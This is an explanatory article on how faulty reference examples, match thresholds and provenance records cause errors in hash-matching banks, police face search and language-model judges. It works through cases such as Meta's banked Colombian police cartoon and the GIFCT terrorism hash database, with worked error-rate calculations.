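# How faulty examples, thresholds and provenance data mislead automated checkers and their reviewers

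## How a checker, its reference examples and its reviewers work together

In an oversight system, an automated checker scores items, such as images, faces or pieces of text, and flags some for review. Many checkers compare each item with stored examples, called exemplars, and flag it if its score reaches a chosen threshold. A reviewer, usually a person but sometimes another model, then decides whether to uphold the flag. Social media platforms use this arrangement to find copies of banned images, police forces use it to identify people in camera footage, and AI developers use it to grade what their models write.

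The main reason to use an automated checker is the volume of material. *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes*, a British explanatory memorandum on intimate images shared without consent, makes the usual argument that a platform can find known images without a person looking at every upload. But the system is only as good as its reference examples, its threshold and its provenance data, which are the records of where a reference example, its label or a checked item came from and what happened to it on the way.

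### The path of one item

Meta, which owns Facebook, explained its procedure for uploaded photographs to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions. The explanation appears in the Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

Before the upload, reviewers propose an image that they think breaks a rule for a bank, a set of reference images that a platform uses to find copies. For the bank in that case, two reviewers had to agree before an image went in. Software then converts the image into a hash, a short string of data that serves as its fingerprint, and files the hash under a policy such as hate speech. When the new photograph arrives, the software hashes it too and looks for a match. Depending on how Meta has configured the bank, the system may delete the photograph, put a warning screen over it, or leave it alone because the bank holds images that reviewers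 have already cleared. It can also pass the match to a reviewer as guidance. If the photograph comes down, the user can appeal.

People make the first and last decisions, and software calculates everything in between. The first decision affects far more posts, because the software repeats it on every copy, while a reviewer who hears an appeal decides about one post.

Human review can also come after the action. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, proposes allowing this in some cases in its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). The draft treats a hash as verified if someone had determined that the image was abusive by the time its hash entered the database. The platform should review the first upload that matches an unverified hash. It may take down later matches to that hash, and any match to a verified hash, without reviewing them first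 if it has enough assurance in the technology. Human moderators should still review "an appropriate proportion" of what the technology detects.

### A bank, a face search and a judge

A bank finds copies of banned images by comparing hashes. In the simplified example in Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), software turns a photograph grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and writes a 1 or a 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. The resulting 25 digits are the hash. The exemplar is the stored hash of a banned image, the score is the percentage of digits on which two hashes agree, and the threshold is the lowest score that counts as a match. (Ofcom instead measures the distance between hashes, which must not exceed a limit.) With a threshold of 90%, an image whose hash differs from the exemplar in two digits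 scores 92% and is flagged. If a third digit differs, the score falls to 88% and the image goes through. The threshold is set below 100% so that the bank can recognise a copy that someone has resized or stamped with a small logo, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes and so finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash records patterns of light and dark, not what the picture shows. In another Ofcom example, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

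A face search compares a submitted face with its exemplars, which are reference photographs with identities attached, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity score. For police in England and Wales, the exemplars are mostly custody photographs on the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes two settings, the number of top matches to return and the face-match threshold, which is the minimum score a candidate needs to appear on the list. An operator can switch the threshold off. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, calls the mode without a threshold "investigation" and the mode with one "identification". Without a threshold, the search returns the most similar faces even when the person is not in the database, in which case every candidate is someone else, ranked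 by resemblance. One threshold does not suit every search, because the range of scores can shift with image quality, as the National Physical Laboratory notes.

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict. The prompt often includes a few worked examples, called exemplars. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used a judge to mark answers to questions about videos. Each exemplar contained a question, the correct answer, a generated answer and a verdict on it. The judge accepted an answer if it gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No", and a "No" counted as a flag. The score is the gap between the two probabilities, and the threshold is zero because the rule takes the likelier word, not because anyone chose that value. Other judges give finer-grained output. The judge in *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, had four examples in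 its prompt in one setting and gave both a label and a rating from 1 to 9, on which an operator could set a cut-off. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, a model that classifies content under a policy the user supplies, recommends four to six short examples close to the boundary, with some on each side.

The judge's examples shift the score of every item that follows, whereas a bank's examples are used to measure how far an item is from its closest match. Ahmad and colleagues describe the influence of the labels on the judge's examples as a bias term on the "Yes" side. Adding a constant to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that constant. A developer who changes the examples in a prompt may therefore have moved the threshold without meaning to.

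### Counting the errors

A checker can make two kinds of error: false positives (items it flags but should not) and misses (items it should flag but does not). How much each matters depends on the base rate, the share of all items that should be flagged. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 items and 1,000 of them break a rule, a base rate of 0.1%. The checker catches 950 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 items that break no rule.

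| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Does not break it | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 950 out of 10,940, or about 8.7%. That is probably not what most people would guess of a checker with a 95% catch rate and a 1% error rate. The 1% is a share of the innocent items, and there are 999 innocent items for every guilty one. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of rule-breaking items that the checker catches and *f* for the share of innocent items that it flags, and

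precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If 10,000 of the million items broke the rule and the checker stayed the same, it would flag 9,500 items correctly and 9,900 wrongly, and its precision would rise to 49%. Precision measured on one platform, or on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad items, is therefore a poor guide to precision in another setting.

The effect persists even when error rates are much smaller. The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports test results for the live systems that scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. They had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the list, and at worst a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging someone who was not, with 10,000 images on the list. Suppose 60,000 people walk past the camera and ten of them are on the list. The system would flag about nine of the ten and, at that worst-case rate, about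 ten people who are not on the list, so roughly half the alerts would be wrong.

In the first example, reviewers who spend two minutes on each of the 10,940 flags in the table will need about 365 hours, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes will reject more than nine in ten. Reviewers will never see the 50 items the checker missed, because those items don't enter the queue. For that reason, Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) says that checking the technology properly is also likely to mean reviewing items it did not detect, which a platform might find through user reports, complaints or sampling.

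### Three places where a fault gets in

Wrong flags often cluster among the innocent items rather than falling evenly over them, and the pattern depends on which part of the system is at fault. The table does not account for this clustering.

If reviewers add a harmless picture to a bank of reference examples and 2,000 people have posted identical copies, the checker flags all 2,000. Each copy matches the stored hash exactly, so even the strictest threshold would not release them. The comparison worked as designed, and the mistake was storing the picture. Meta made this mistake when it banked the Colombian police cartoon.

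A badly set threshold does harm even when every exemplar is sound. A threshold that is too low makes the checker flag innocent items that resemble an exemplar, while one that is too high lets altered copies and poorly lit faces through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary, describes this trade-off in automated moderation generally. No setting is technically correct, and the Home Office leaves the police to choose the balance according to operational circumstances.

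Faulty provenance data can lead people to act wrongly on a score without changing the score itself. If a custody photograph is filed under the wrong name, a search can match the right face with a deservedly high score and still send officers to the wrong person. Similarly, if a database entry describes a hash as verified when nobody ever looked at the image, a platform with confidence in its technology could, under Ofcom's draft code, skip the first-match review that an unverified hash would have received.

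ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, a documentation page on how the moderation tool Coop works with Meta's open-source matching software, calls a match against a verified database "a strong, reliable signal". That seems fair as a claim that two images are the same, but the match gives no evidence about whether the stored image belonged in the database.

### What a reviewer has to be able to see

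Organisations that run checkers tend to answer these problems with a human check. The Home Office says that police never rely solely on the machine, and that a trained officer's check makes it "far less likely" that police will arrest the wrong person. Ofcom calls human oversight an essential safeguard and wants more of it where a platform uses unverified hashes or has tuned its matching to catch as much as possible.

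Human review makes sense because a person can read a caption, recognise satire or ring a witness, while an automated tool, as SCL points out, has only the post and perhaps some other data from the platform. But the benefit needs separate evidence. The National Physical Laboratory excluded operators' decisions from its evaluation, so its results cover only the algorithm, and the Home Office's guide gives no figure for how many wrong matches officers reject.

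A review is most useful when the reviewer is unlikely to make the same errors as the checker. Signal dependence means that the reviewer judges from evidence the checker supplied, so faults in that evidence can mislead both. For example, a reviewer's screen might show an uploaded image, a banked image and the words "100% match". She sees that the images are identical and upholds the flag. She is right that they match, but she has only repeated the checker's comparison. If the banked image was harmless, she has confirmed a false positive.

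Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, treat evidence as a collection of separate cues, some of which the human and the AI both hold. In their model, a perfectly rational worker who combines her own cues with the AI's is always at least as accurate as either alone, and strictly more accurate unless the AI's evidence already contains hers. In that case she has nothing to add, however careful or intelligent she is. Real reviewers may do worse by counting the shared cues twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this error, correlation neglect, as treating the human's and the AI's signals as independent given the truth when they are not. If there is no overlap, the assumption of independence is correct.

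An experiment with 227 radiologists provides similar but less clear evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave them chest X-rays either alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history, which the AI did not have, improved their diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not on average, even though they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. This was partly because the radiologists did not allow for the fact that the AI had read the same X-ray, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. But the radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so dependence neglect is not the whole explanation, and the experiment did not involve faulty exemplars.

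A reviewer of flags needs to see the item in its context and to have some independent way to judge the exemplar, either the original image or at least a trustworthy record of who labelled it and why. A bank may not be able to provide the original image. Ofcom notes that keeping originals can be costly and in some cases potentially illegal, and that without them it may be impossible to verify a match. For a language-model judge, OpenAI suggests asking for a short rationale with each verdict, which lets a reviewer see which rule the model applied. But the rationale comes from the same model and prompt as the verdict, so it is not independent evidence, and a reviewer who suspects the worked examples has to read them.

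The reviewer also needs to know how close the match was. Under Ofcom's draft code, a platform that finds an innocent image behind a perceptual match may conclude from that image that the stored hash is wrong only if it reasonably believes the two hashes match exactly. If the match is inexact, the reference example may be sound and the threshold too permissive. A reviewer who sees only the word "match" can reverse the flag, but she cannot tell whether the example or the threshold needs fixing.

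## Choosing and labelling the examples in a matching bank

When a reviewer adds an image to a bank, she is predicting that every later copy will break the same rule, whoever posts it and for whatever reason. Sometimes the prediction is wrong from the start because the image was harmless. Sometimes it holds for a propagandist's post but not for a newspaper's, or holds for a few years until the image's meaning changes. Even if every entry is sound, the bank can omit material it should include, or hold far more from one movement than from another. Some of these defects cause false positives and others cause misses.

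### A harmless cartoon

The Colombian police cartoon was wrongly added to a matching bank, and the Oversight Board reconstructed what happened to it. In September 2020, during widespread protests after a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted the cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. It imitated the crest of the National Police. Three uniformed figures with batons raised over their heads appeared to be kicking and beating another figure, who lay on the ground with blood beneath his head and a book and pencil next to him. The lettering gave the force's name, followed by "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

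A Meta reviewer mistakenly added the same cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations, a category within the company's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. This happened even though two reviewers had to agree. In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the comment, the software matched it to the bank and Meta took it down. Three people had viewed it and nobody had reported it. Meta can set a bank to scan existing posts as well as new uploads, which is presumably how the software found such an old one.

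When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal but changed the reason, saying the cartoon broke its rule on violence and incitement. It later told the Board that both decisions were wrong. Of 215 appeals against removals of the cartoon, 210 succeeded, so this user's was presumably one of the five that failed. Each successful appeal restored a post, but none removed the cartoon from the bank.

Meta was already running two systems to detect this kind of problem. One looks for banked images whose removal users often overturn on appeal, and the other looks for banked images that have gone viral. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at around the time the comment was removed, but Meta had still not reviewed the image a month later, when the Board took up the case. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had alerted the people responsible for re-reviewing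 it. Meta restored the comment and the other copies, and cancelled the penalties on the accounts, only after the Board took up the case.

The two-reviewer rule prevents fewer errors if both reviewers tend to misread the same pictures. Suppose that two reviewers each look at the same 1,000 harmless images and each wrongly condemns 50. If their mistakes are independent, they will both condemn only two or three of the same images (5% of 5% of 1,000 is 2.5). But if 40 of the images are satire that everyone on the team misreads, and only each reviewer's other ten mistakes are random slips, all 40 go into the bank and the second reviewer prevents only about ten of the 50 errors. A parody of an official crest, with figures beating a man and a joke for a caption, could easily be one of the 40, although the Board's decision does not explain how the reviewers came to agree.

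### Why the traffic matters more than the number of bad entries

A bank repeats a mistake on every copy, so the harm from a wrong entry depends on how many copies people post. Suppose ten of a bank's 10,000 entries are wrong. Each correct entry matches one item a day, nine of the wrong entries match five each, and the tenth, a popular cartoon, matches 2,000.

| Entries | Number | Matches per entry per day | Flags per day |
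|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,990 | 1 | 9,990 |
| Wrong, seldom posted | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong, widely posted | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 12,035 |

The wrong entries make up 0.1% of the bank but cause 2,045 of the 12,035 flags, or about 17%. The cartoon alone causes 2,000 of these. If the operator deletes it, 45 of the remaining 10,035 flags are wrong, or less than 0.5%. If the operator finds and deletes the other nine wrong entries instead, the share of wrong flags falls only from 17.0% to 16.7%.

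To put it generally, let *n* be the number of items a day that come close enough to an entry to match it, and let *w* be the share of those items that break no rule. If each item matches only one entry, then

false positives per day = the sum of *n* × *w* over all entries.

The proportion of entries that are wrong does not appear in this formula. An operator who knows that 99.9% of the entries are correct therefore doesn't know whether 1% or 50% of the flags are mistakes. (For the same reason, an audit that samples flags would find the cartoon quickly, while one that samples entries would probably miss it.)

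The example makes one bad entry far more popular than the good ones, which may be realistic. People share a joke about the police freely, whereas a platform deletes real recruitment posters and people who share them risk losing their accounts. Reviewers are also more likely to come across a popular image, so they have more chances to bank it by mistake. It is still a guess that wrong entries attract more traffic than correct ones, and Meta has not given the Board's readers the figures that would test it. The company counted how many copies of the Colombian cartoon it had removed, but barred the Board from publishing the number, saying that it did not accurately reflect the quality of its systems. The 215 appeals show only that Meta removed the cartoon at least 215 times. If one affected user in 20 appealed, Meta removed it about 4,300 times, and if one in 100 did, about 21,500 times.

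At 2,000 matches a day, an alert left unread for a month allows another 60,000 wrong flags.

### What the Board asked for and what Meta did

The Board recommended that Meta reassess a banked image when users often appeal against its removal and often win. It also recommended that Meta limit the time between selecting an image for re-review and taking it out of the bank if it proves harmless. Finally, it recommended that Meta publish, for each content policy, how often harmless material ends up in a bank.

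Meta agreed to carry out the first in part. Its page *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which some teams already had and others were expected to adopt. The breaker pauses a cluster of banked content for another review once a few appeals have succeeded and the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. Meta was also in the early stages of testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to find patterns in the causes of false positives. Some teams were building a tool to distinguish an algorithm's mistakes from a reviewer's. If a banked image proves harmless, reviewers move it to a bank of cleared images.

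The circuit breaker seems the most useful of these, because it acts before a reviewer has to. In the cartoon's case the alarm worked, but the removals continued while nobody looked at it. Meta's page does not give the breaker's actual settings, but suppose that ten successful appeals trip it and that one affected user in 20 appeals and wins. An image with 2,000 matches a day would produce 100 successful appeals a day and trip the breaker in about two and a half hours, while an image with five matches a day would take 40 days. The breaker therefore acts soonest on the images that do the most harm. It does nothing for an image whose posters don't appeal, perhaps because they have abandoned the account or don't expect to win.

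Meta said its banks differ too much for a single standard on time limits. For some established banks, its teams identify, within 48 hours, images with a high rate of appeal for possible re-review. The 48 hours do not include correcting the bank, and in the example above 4,000 wrong flags would already have gone out. Meta said it would aim to share its time limits with the Board.

Meta refused to publish error rates in the form the Board had asked for. It argued that a bank is one part of a larger system, in which a later step may correct an earlier error, so figures for single banks would be misleading. This argument has some merit for a bank whose matches go to a reviewer. But Meta's software removed the cartoon automatically, and the later steps helped only some of the people who appealed.

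In an appendix to its report on the Board for the second half of 2024, Meta said it was compiling an overview of its enforcement accuracy under various policies to share confidentially with the Board. It was responding to a recommendation from a different case, about breast cancer photographs, in which the Board had asked for the number of automated removals under each policy and the share that human reviewers reversed. If the overview covers the banks, only the Board will be able to use it to judge them.

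### Images that break the rule only in some posts

A still from an Islamic State video might be propaganda on a supporter's account and part of a news story in a newspaper, but both copies have the same hash. The reviewer who banked the image may have judged the original post correctly, but the bank stores the image without the post. In the formula above, *w* is 1 for the police cartoon, which broke no rule anywhere, and between 0 and 1 for an image like this.

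The share of correct flags also changes with the news. If supporters post the still 80 times on an ordinary day and journalists post it 20 times, 80% of the flags are correct. If supporters again post it 80 times after an attack but journalists use it 400 times, the share falls to 17%, even though the entry and the threshold haven't changed.

The problem grows when companies share a bank. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit whose members are technology companies, runs a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. When a member finds such material on its platform, it can add a hash of it to the database, and other members can then look for copies. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. About 92% carried a label for the kind of behaviour, and of those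 labels 76% were for glorifying terrorist acts, 16% for graphic violence, 6% for recruitment and instruction, and 2% for imminent threats.

Context matters most for the glorification label. GIFCT's earlier guide to the labels (2021) defined glorification as content that praises, condones or celebrates attacks after the fact. Some images do this by themselves, such as a poster with a slogan. But a photograph of an attacker can celebrate him or identify him, depending on the words around it, which the hash does not include. If we multiply the two percentages, roughly 70% of the whole database carries this label. That figure measures how much of the database is exposed to the problem, not how often it occurs.

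GIFCT hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to examine its effect on human rights. BSR's *Human Rights Assessment* (2021) reports that interviewees shared the worry that an overbroad database would lead platforms to remove political speech, journalism and material that exposes human rights abuses. Removal can also destroy evidence that courts and investigators may need, such as a video of a killing, even when the platform was right to take it down. BSR notes that US law limits how long companies can keep most removed content, in many cases to 90 days.

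In GIFCT's favour, each member decides what to do about a match, so adding a hash to the database does not by itself delete anything on another platform. In GIFCT's own illustration, the second platform sends the content to a human reviewer. Some of the people BSR spoke to feared that small companies would lack the staff for this, but others who knew such companies said they often have to review by hand because they cannot moderate automatically. In those cases, the news report stays up if the reviewer reads it. Automatic deletion is easier to defend for material that is unlawful in any setting, such as images of child sexual abuse, than for material whose meaning depends on the post.

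### Gaps and over-representation

A bank can only find copies of what it holds, so gaps in coverage cause misses. GIFCT's database had a large gap by design. Its founding companies could not agree on a definition of terrorism, so they settled on material from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list. GIFCT explained that, in practice, nearly all the hashes concerned al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State or other groups on the list. After a man livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the companies made an exception for attackers' own footage.

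The database did not include the manifestos of far-right attackers. Anders Breivik released a 1,518-page document before his attacks in Norway in 2011, and the attackers in Christchurch and in El Paso, Texas, both published texts before theirs. None of the three belonged to a listed organisation, and the database accepted only images and videos, while manifestos usually circulate as PDFs. Members could therefore share hashes of the Christchurch video but not of the manifesto, which the El Paso attacker cited as an inspiration a few months later.

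In July 2021, about 93% of the hashed content in the database carried the labels for UN-listed organisations, and the other 7% came from three attacks. BSR described the database as "focused predominantly on organizations that distort Islam" and attributed this to a general bias in counterterrorism, which GIFCT had not caused but could help perpetuate.

An extra entry in a bank, unlike an extra example in a judge's prompt, affects only items that resemble it. A thousand more Islamic State posters will not make the software any more likely to flag an unrelated photograph of a mosque. Over-representation does harm through ordinary mistakes. If 9,000 entries concern one movement and 1,000 another, and one entry in 1,000 is wrong, we should expect nine wrong entries for the first movement and one for the second. The people who lose posts as a result are mostly those who write about the first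 movement, report on it or live where it operates. BSR's interviewees feared that overbroad removals would affect Muslims most for this reason.

A checker's flags can also hide a gap in the bank's coverage. If two movements each produce 1,000 rule-breaking posts a day, and the bank covers 90% of one movement's material and 20% of the other's, the checker will flag 900 posts from the first and 200 from the second. The first movement will then account for 82% of the correct flags. A manager who judges the threat by the flags will send more staff to look for the first movement's material, and the gap will widen further if the platform turns upheld flags into new entries.

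Broader criteria reduce misses but increase the risk of wrong inclusions. Agreeing that an unaffiliated person's post is violent extremism is much harder than checking whether a video comes from a listed organisation. BSR recommended that GIFCT define terrorist content by behaviour rather than by group, partly because far-right attackers often belong to no group and partly because definitions by group had contributed to discrimination against Muslims. But it also warned that a wider database could expand to include hate speech and non-violent extremism, and it wanted the definition to be as narrow as possible.

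GIFCT has since broadened its criteria to cover attackers' manifestos and branded propaganda, and it now uses behavioural labels alongside the UN list. It is hard to say how far this has corrected the imbalance, because GIFCT breaks its hashes down by behaviour and incident, not by ideology. About 13% of the hashes carry a label for a particular attack. The attacks in Christchurch, in Halle in Germany and in Buffalo in New York, all by far-right attackers, account for 169,310 hashes, or about 7% of the database. This is a minimum for far-right material, since the behavioural labels may cover a good deal more. Outsiders can't settle the question by examining the hashes, because hashes don't reveal what the images show and only the companies that submitted them have ever held the originals. BSR found near-consensus in 2021 that a third party should review the database.

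A few large companies contributed most of the hashes in the database, and BSR also reported a concern that their judgements about what counts as terrorism could spread to platforms with different users and rules. The large companies told BSR that they treated the database mainly as a source of tips. It increased removals much more at small companies, which therefore depend most on entries that were mostly chosen by others.

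### Many versions of one image

The 2.4 million hashes in GIFCT's database represent about 408,000 distinct items, or nearly six hashes for each. Some of the extra hashes may come from members who used different software on the same file, since the database supports more than one kind of hash. Others exist because people crop, re-encode or edit a video to get it past the filters. About 5% of the database, or 119,764 hashes, is labelled as the attackers' video of a single killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022.

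These near-duplicates are useful when the original belongs in the bank. A heavily edited copy may fall outside the threshold of the first hash but match the hash of another edit, so a bank with many versions misses fewer copies. But if reviewers have mistakenly banked six versions of a harmless cartoon, deleting one may leave the other five matching the same posts. Appeals also spread across the versions, so each may collect too few to set off an alarm. Meta's circuit breaker pauses a cluster of content rather than a single entry, which should help if the cluster contains all the versions.

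Near-duplicates also make the number of hashes in a bank a poor guide to how much material it covers. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) gives the same figure of about 408,000 distinct items for the end of 2024. The database therefore gained about 123,500 hashes during 2025 while the number of distinct items hardly changed. Nearly all the additions may have been new versions of old material, or new items may have roughly balanced those that members deleted. The year before, distinct items rose by 38,000, while the number of hashes fell slightly because members had removed some they no longer needed. The Udaipur label's 5% likewise reflects how many versions of the video members hashed, not how much of the world's terrorism it represents.

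An image can also be a poor example because it is too generic. Meta's PDQ, the hashing software that GIFCT mainly uses, gives every image a quality score for its level of detail, and a featureless image scores zero. If a member banked a nearly black frame from the start of a propaganda film, many other nearly black frames might match it, and almost none would be related to the film. An operator can keep most such frames out, without judging what they show, by refusing entries below a minimum quality score.

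### Entries that have gone out of date

An entry that was correct when added can become wrong later. Opponents of a militant group may start using its emblem to mock it, or the platform may relax the rule that the image broke. The entry then causes false positives, although a review of the original decision would find no mistake. Extremists also adopt pictures that used to be innocent, and the checker misses these until someone adds them to the bank. GIFCT lists changes in how extremists use or reappropriate content among the reasons members reassess a hash.

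Members need the original image to reassess an entry, but privacy law obliges each member to delete it when that member's own retention period ends. GIFCT accepts this as another reason to remove the hash, though without the hash, matching may miss material that is still circulating. If the member keeps the hash and the meaning has changed, or the entry was wrong from the start, it has only the newly matched posts to judge the entry by.

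Other members can report a doubtful hash by disagreeing with its label or its inclusion, and everyone who takes part can see the comment. At the end of 2025, about 2% of the hashes had any feedback, roughly 48,000 out of 2.4 million. The vast majority of it expressed agreement. That is mildly reassuring about the 2%, but members choose which hashes to comment on, and a member that disagrees with a label can ignore the match instead of reporting it. A working group had proposed ways to make the database more accurate and transparent, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says that the organisation would carry out the recommendations during 2025. The share of hashes with feedback was about the same at the end of that year as at the end of 2024.

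### Labels that depend on dialect

People who label images can also make more mistakes about some speakers than about others, though the classic evidence concerns text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that, in collections of tweets used to train hate speech detectors, human labellers had marked tweets with features of African American English as toxic more often than other tweets. Models trained on these labels learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to call such tweets offensive. When Sap and colleagues told labellers a tweet's likely dialect, the labellers became significantly less likely to call it offensive, which suggests that part of the problem was unfamiliarity with how the words are used. These results are old and don't show how often the moderation models of 2026 make the same mistake.

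In a bank, this kind of error would affect captioned images and memes. Suppose reviewers consider 10,000 harmless captioned images in each of two dialects, and wrongly condemn 1% of those in the dialect they know and 2% of those in the other. With one reviewer per image, the bank gains 100 wrong entries from the first dialect and 200 from the second. If two reviewers must agree and their mistakes are independent, the numbers fall to one and four. Requiring agreement prevents nearly all the errors, but the second dialect now has four times as many as the first instead of twice as many. If both reviewers misunderstand the same expressions, which seems likelier with an unfamiliar dialect, the second reviewer prevents far fewer errors and many more than four harmless images enter the bank.

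If the first reviewer doesn't speak the dialect, a second reviewer who does would help more than another who doesn't. To find out where it needs such reviewers, a platform has to measure its errors separately for each language and, where it can, each dialect. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish error rates by country and language for each of its policies, and Meta's report for the second half of 2024 still listed this as a long-term project.

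## Choosing the examples shown to a language-model judge

A bank fails mainly because entries are mislabelled, missing or out of date. The examples in a language-model judge's prompt can distort its verdicts even when all their labels are correct, because the verdicts also depend on how many examples carry each label, what order they come in and which ones the developer happened to pick.

The judge is usually a frozen model, meaning the developer does not retrain it. The examples are part of the text from which it predicts the next word, so if three of four examples end in "Yes", the judge is more likely to answer "Yes" whatever item it is judging.

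### Earlier findings on classifiers

Researchers first described these effects in models prompted to sort text into categories. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) identified three biases in GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model. As *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises them, the model favoured labels that were frequent among its examples, labels that came late in the prompt, and words that were common in its training text.

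Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, showed that reordering the same examples could change a model's accuracy from nearly the best known to little better than guessing. An order that worked well for one model did not work well for another. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that it is still hard to find orders that work well everywhere.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels on the examples with random ones and found that this barely hurt performance in 12 models. They concluded that examples help largely by showing which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to format the output. But larger models follow flipped labels more readily, as Mazzoni and Failla (2026) note in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, so for current models it is risky to infer from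 the 2022 result that one mislabelled example does less harm than a lopsided set.

### A judge with mostly accepting examples

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether label balance affects a judge the way it affects a classifier. A video model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, answered questions about short clips, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, marked each answer against the correct one. The questions came from two datasets. NExT-QA has clips averaging 44 seconds and answers that are often several words long, while MSVD-QA has clips shorter than ten seconds and mostly one-word answers.

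For each dataset, two people marked the same 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 85% of the NExT-QA answers and 86% of the MSVD-QA answers, and another model, Claude Opus 4.7, decided the rest. The judge then marked the same answers under four sets of examples, each time with four worked examples in its prompt. One set had one acceptance and three rejections, two had two of each, and one had three acceptances and one rejection. The answers were the same for every set, so any change in the verdicts came from the examples.

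| Dataset | Acceptances among the examples | Judge accepted | People accepted | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 25% | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 |
| NExT-QA | 50%, first set | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 |
| NExT-QA | 50%, second set | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 |
| NExT-QA | 75% | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 |
| MSVD-QA | 25% | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 |
| MSVD-QA | 50%, first set | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 |
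| MSVD-QA | 50%, second set | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 |
| MSVD-QA | 75% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 |

When the prompt included three examples of accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. Three examples of rejected answers did not cause a comparable shift toward rejection.

A "No" from this judge counts as a flag, so its false accepts are misses. People rejected 87 of the NExT-QA answers. The judge flagged 47 of those with one balanced set of examples and 54 with the other, but only 21 with the acceptance-heavy set. Someone using the judge to compare video models would mistake these extra false accepts for better performance. On the full NExT-QA test set, the judge marked 82.2% of answers correct with the acceptance-heavy examples and an average of 55.4% with the other three sets.

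The judge still performed poorly with balanced examples. With the first balanced set, it misjudged 82 of the 200 NExT-QA answers, compared with 73 with the acceptance-heavy set. Its acceptance rate looked right only because its 40 false accepts and 42 false rejects nearly cancelled out. The acceptance-heavy examples therefore changed the kind of mistake the judge made much more than the number of mistakes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Ahmad and colleagues report scores of 0.17 to 0.36 between the judge and people, compared with 0.69 between the two people.

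### Why the effect might run in one direction

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so accepting examples push it further that way, while rejecting examples first have to overcome the lean. Their table supports this only weakly, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three cases out of four. Small models don't generally prefer the word "Yes" either. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models on yes-or-no questions and found a moderate lean towards "No" across all of them.

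The asymmetry could also arise without any lean, if the examples add roughly the same amount to the "Yes" side for every answer. Suppose that 60 of 200 answers narrowly fail and five narrowly pass. A small push towards "Yes" would then change 60 verdicts, while an equal push towards "No" would change five. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the gap between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for each answer, which a researcher would need to determine which explanation is right.

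Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B and other judges change their scores when an irrelevant remark is attached to an answer, such as a claim that someone has carefully revised it. They found directions in the models' internal activations that correspond to these score changes, and could reproduce or undo a change by moving the activations along those directions. The same method might show whether accepting examples affect a judge in a similar way.

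### How far the result can be trusted

A jump of 20 or 30 points on identical answers is much too large to be chance variation among 200 items, but the balance of labels may not have caused all of it. The evidence comes from one small judge, one video model and one acceptance-heavy set of four examples. Ahmad and colleagues used that set for both datasets, so the finding depends on those particular examples.

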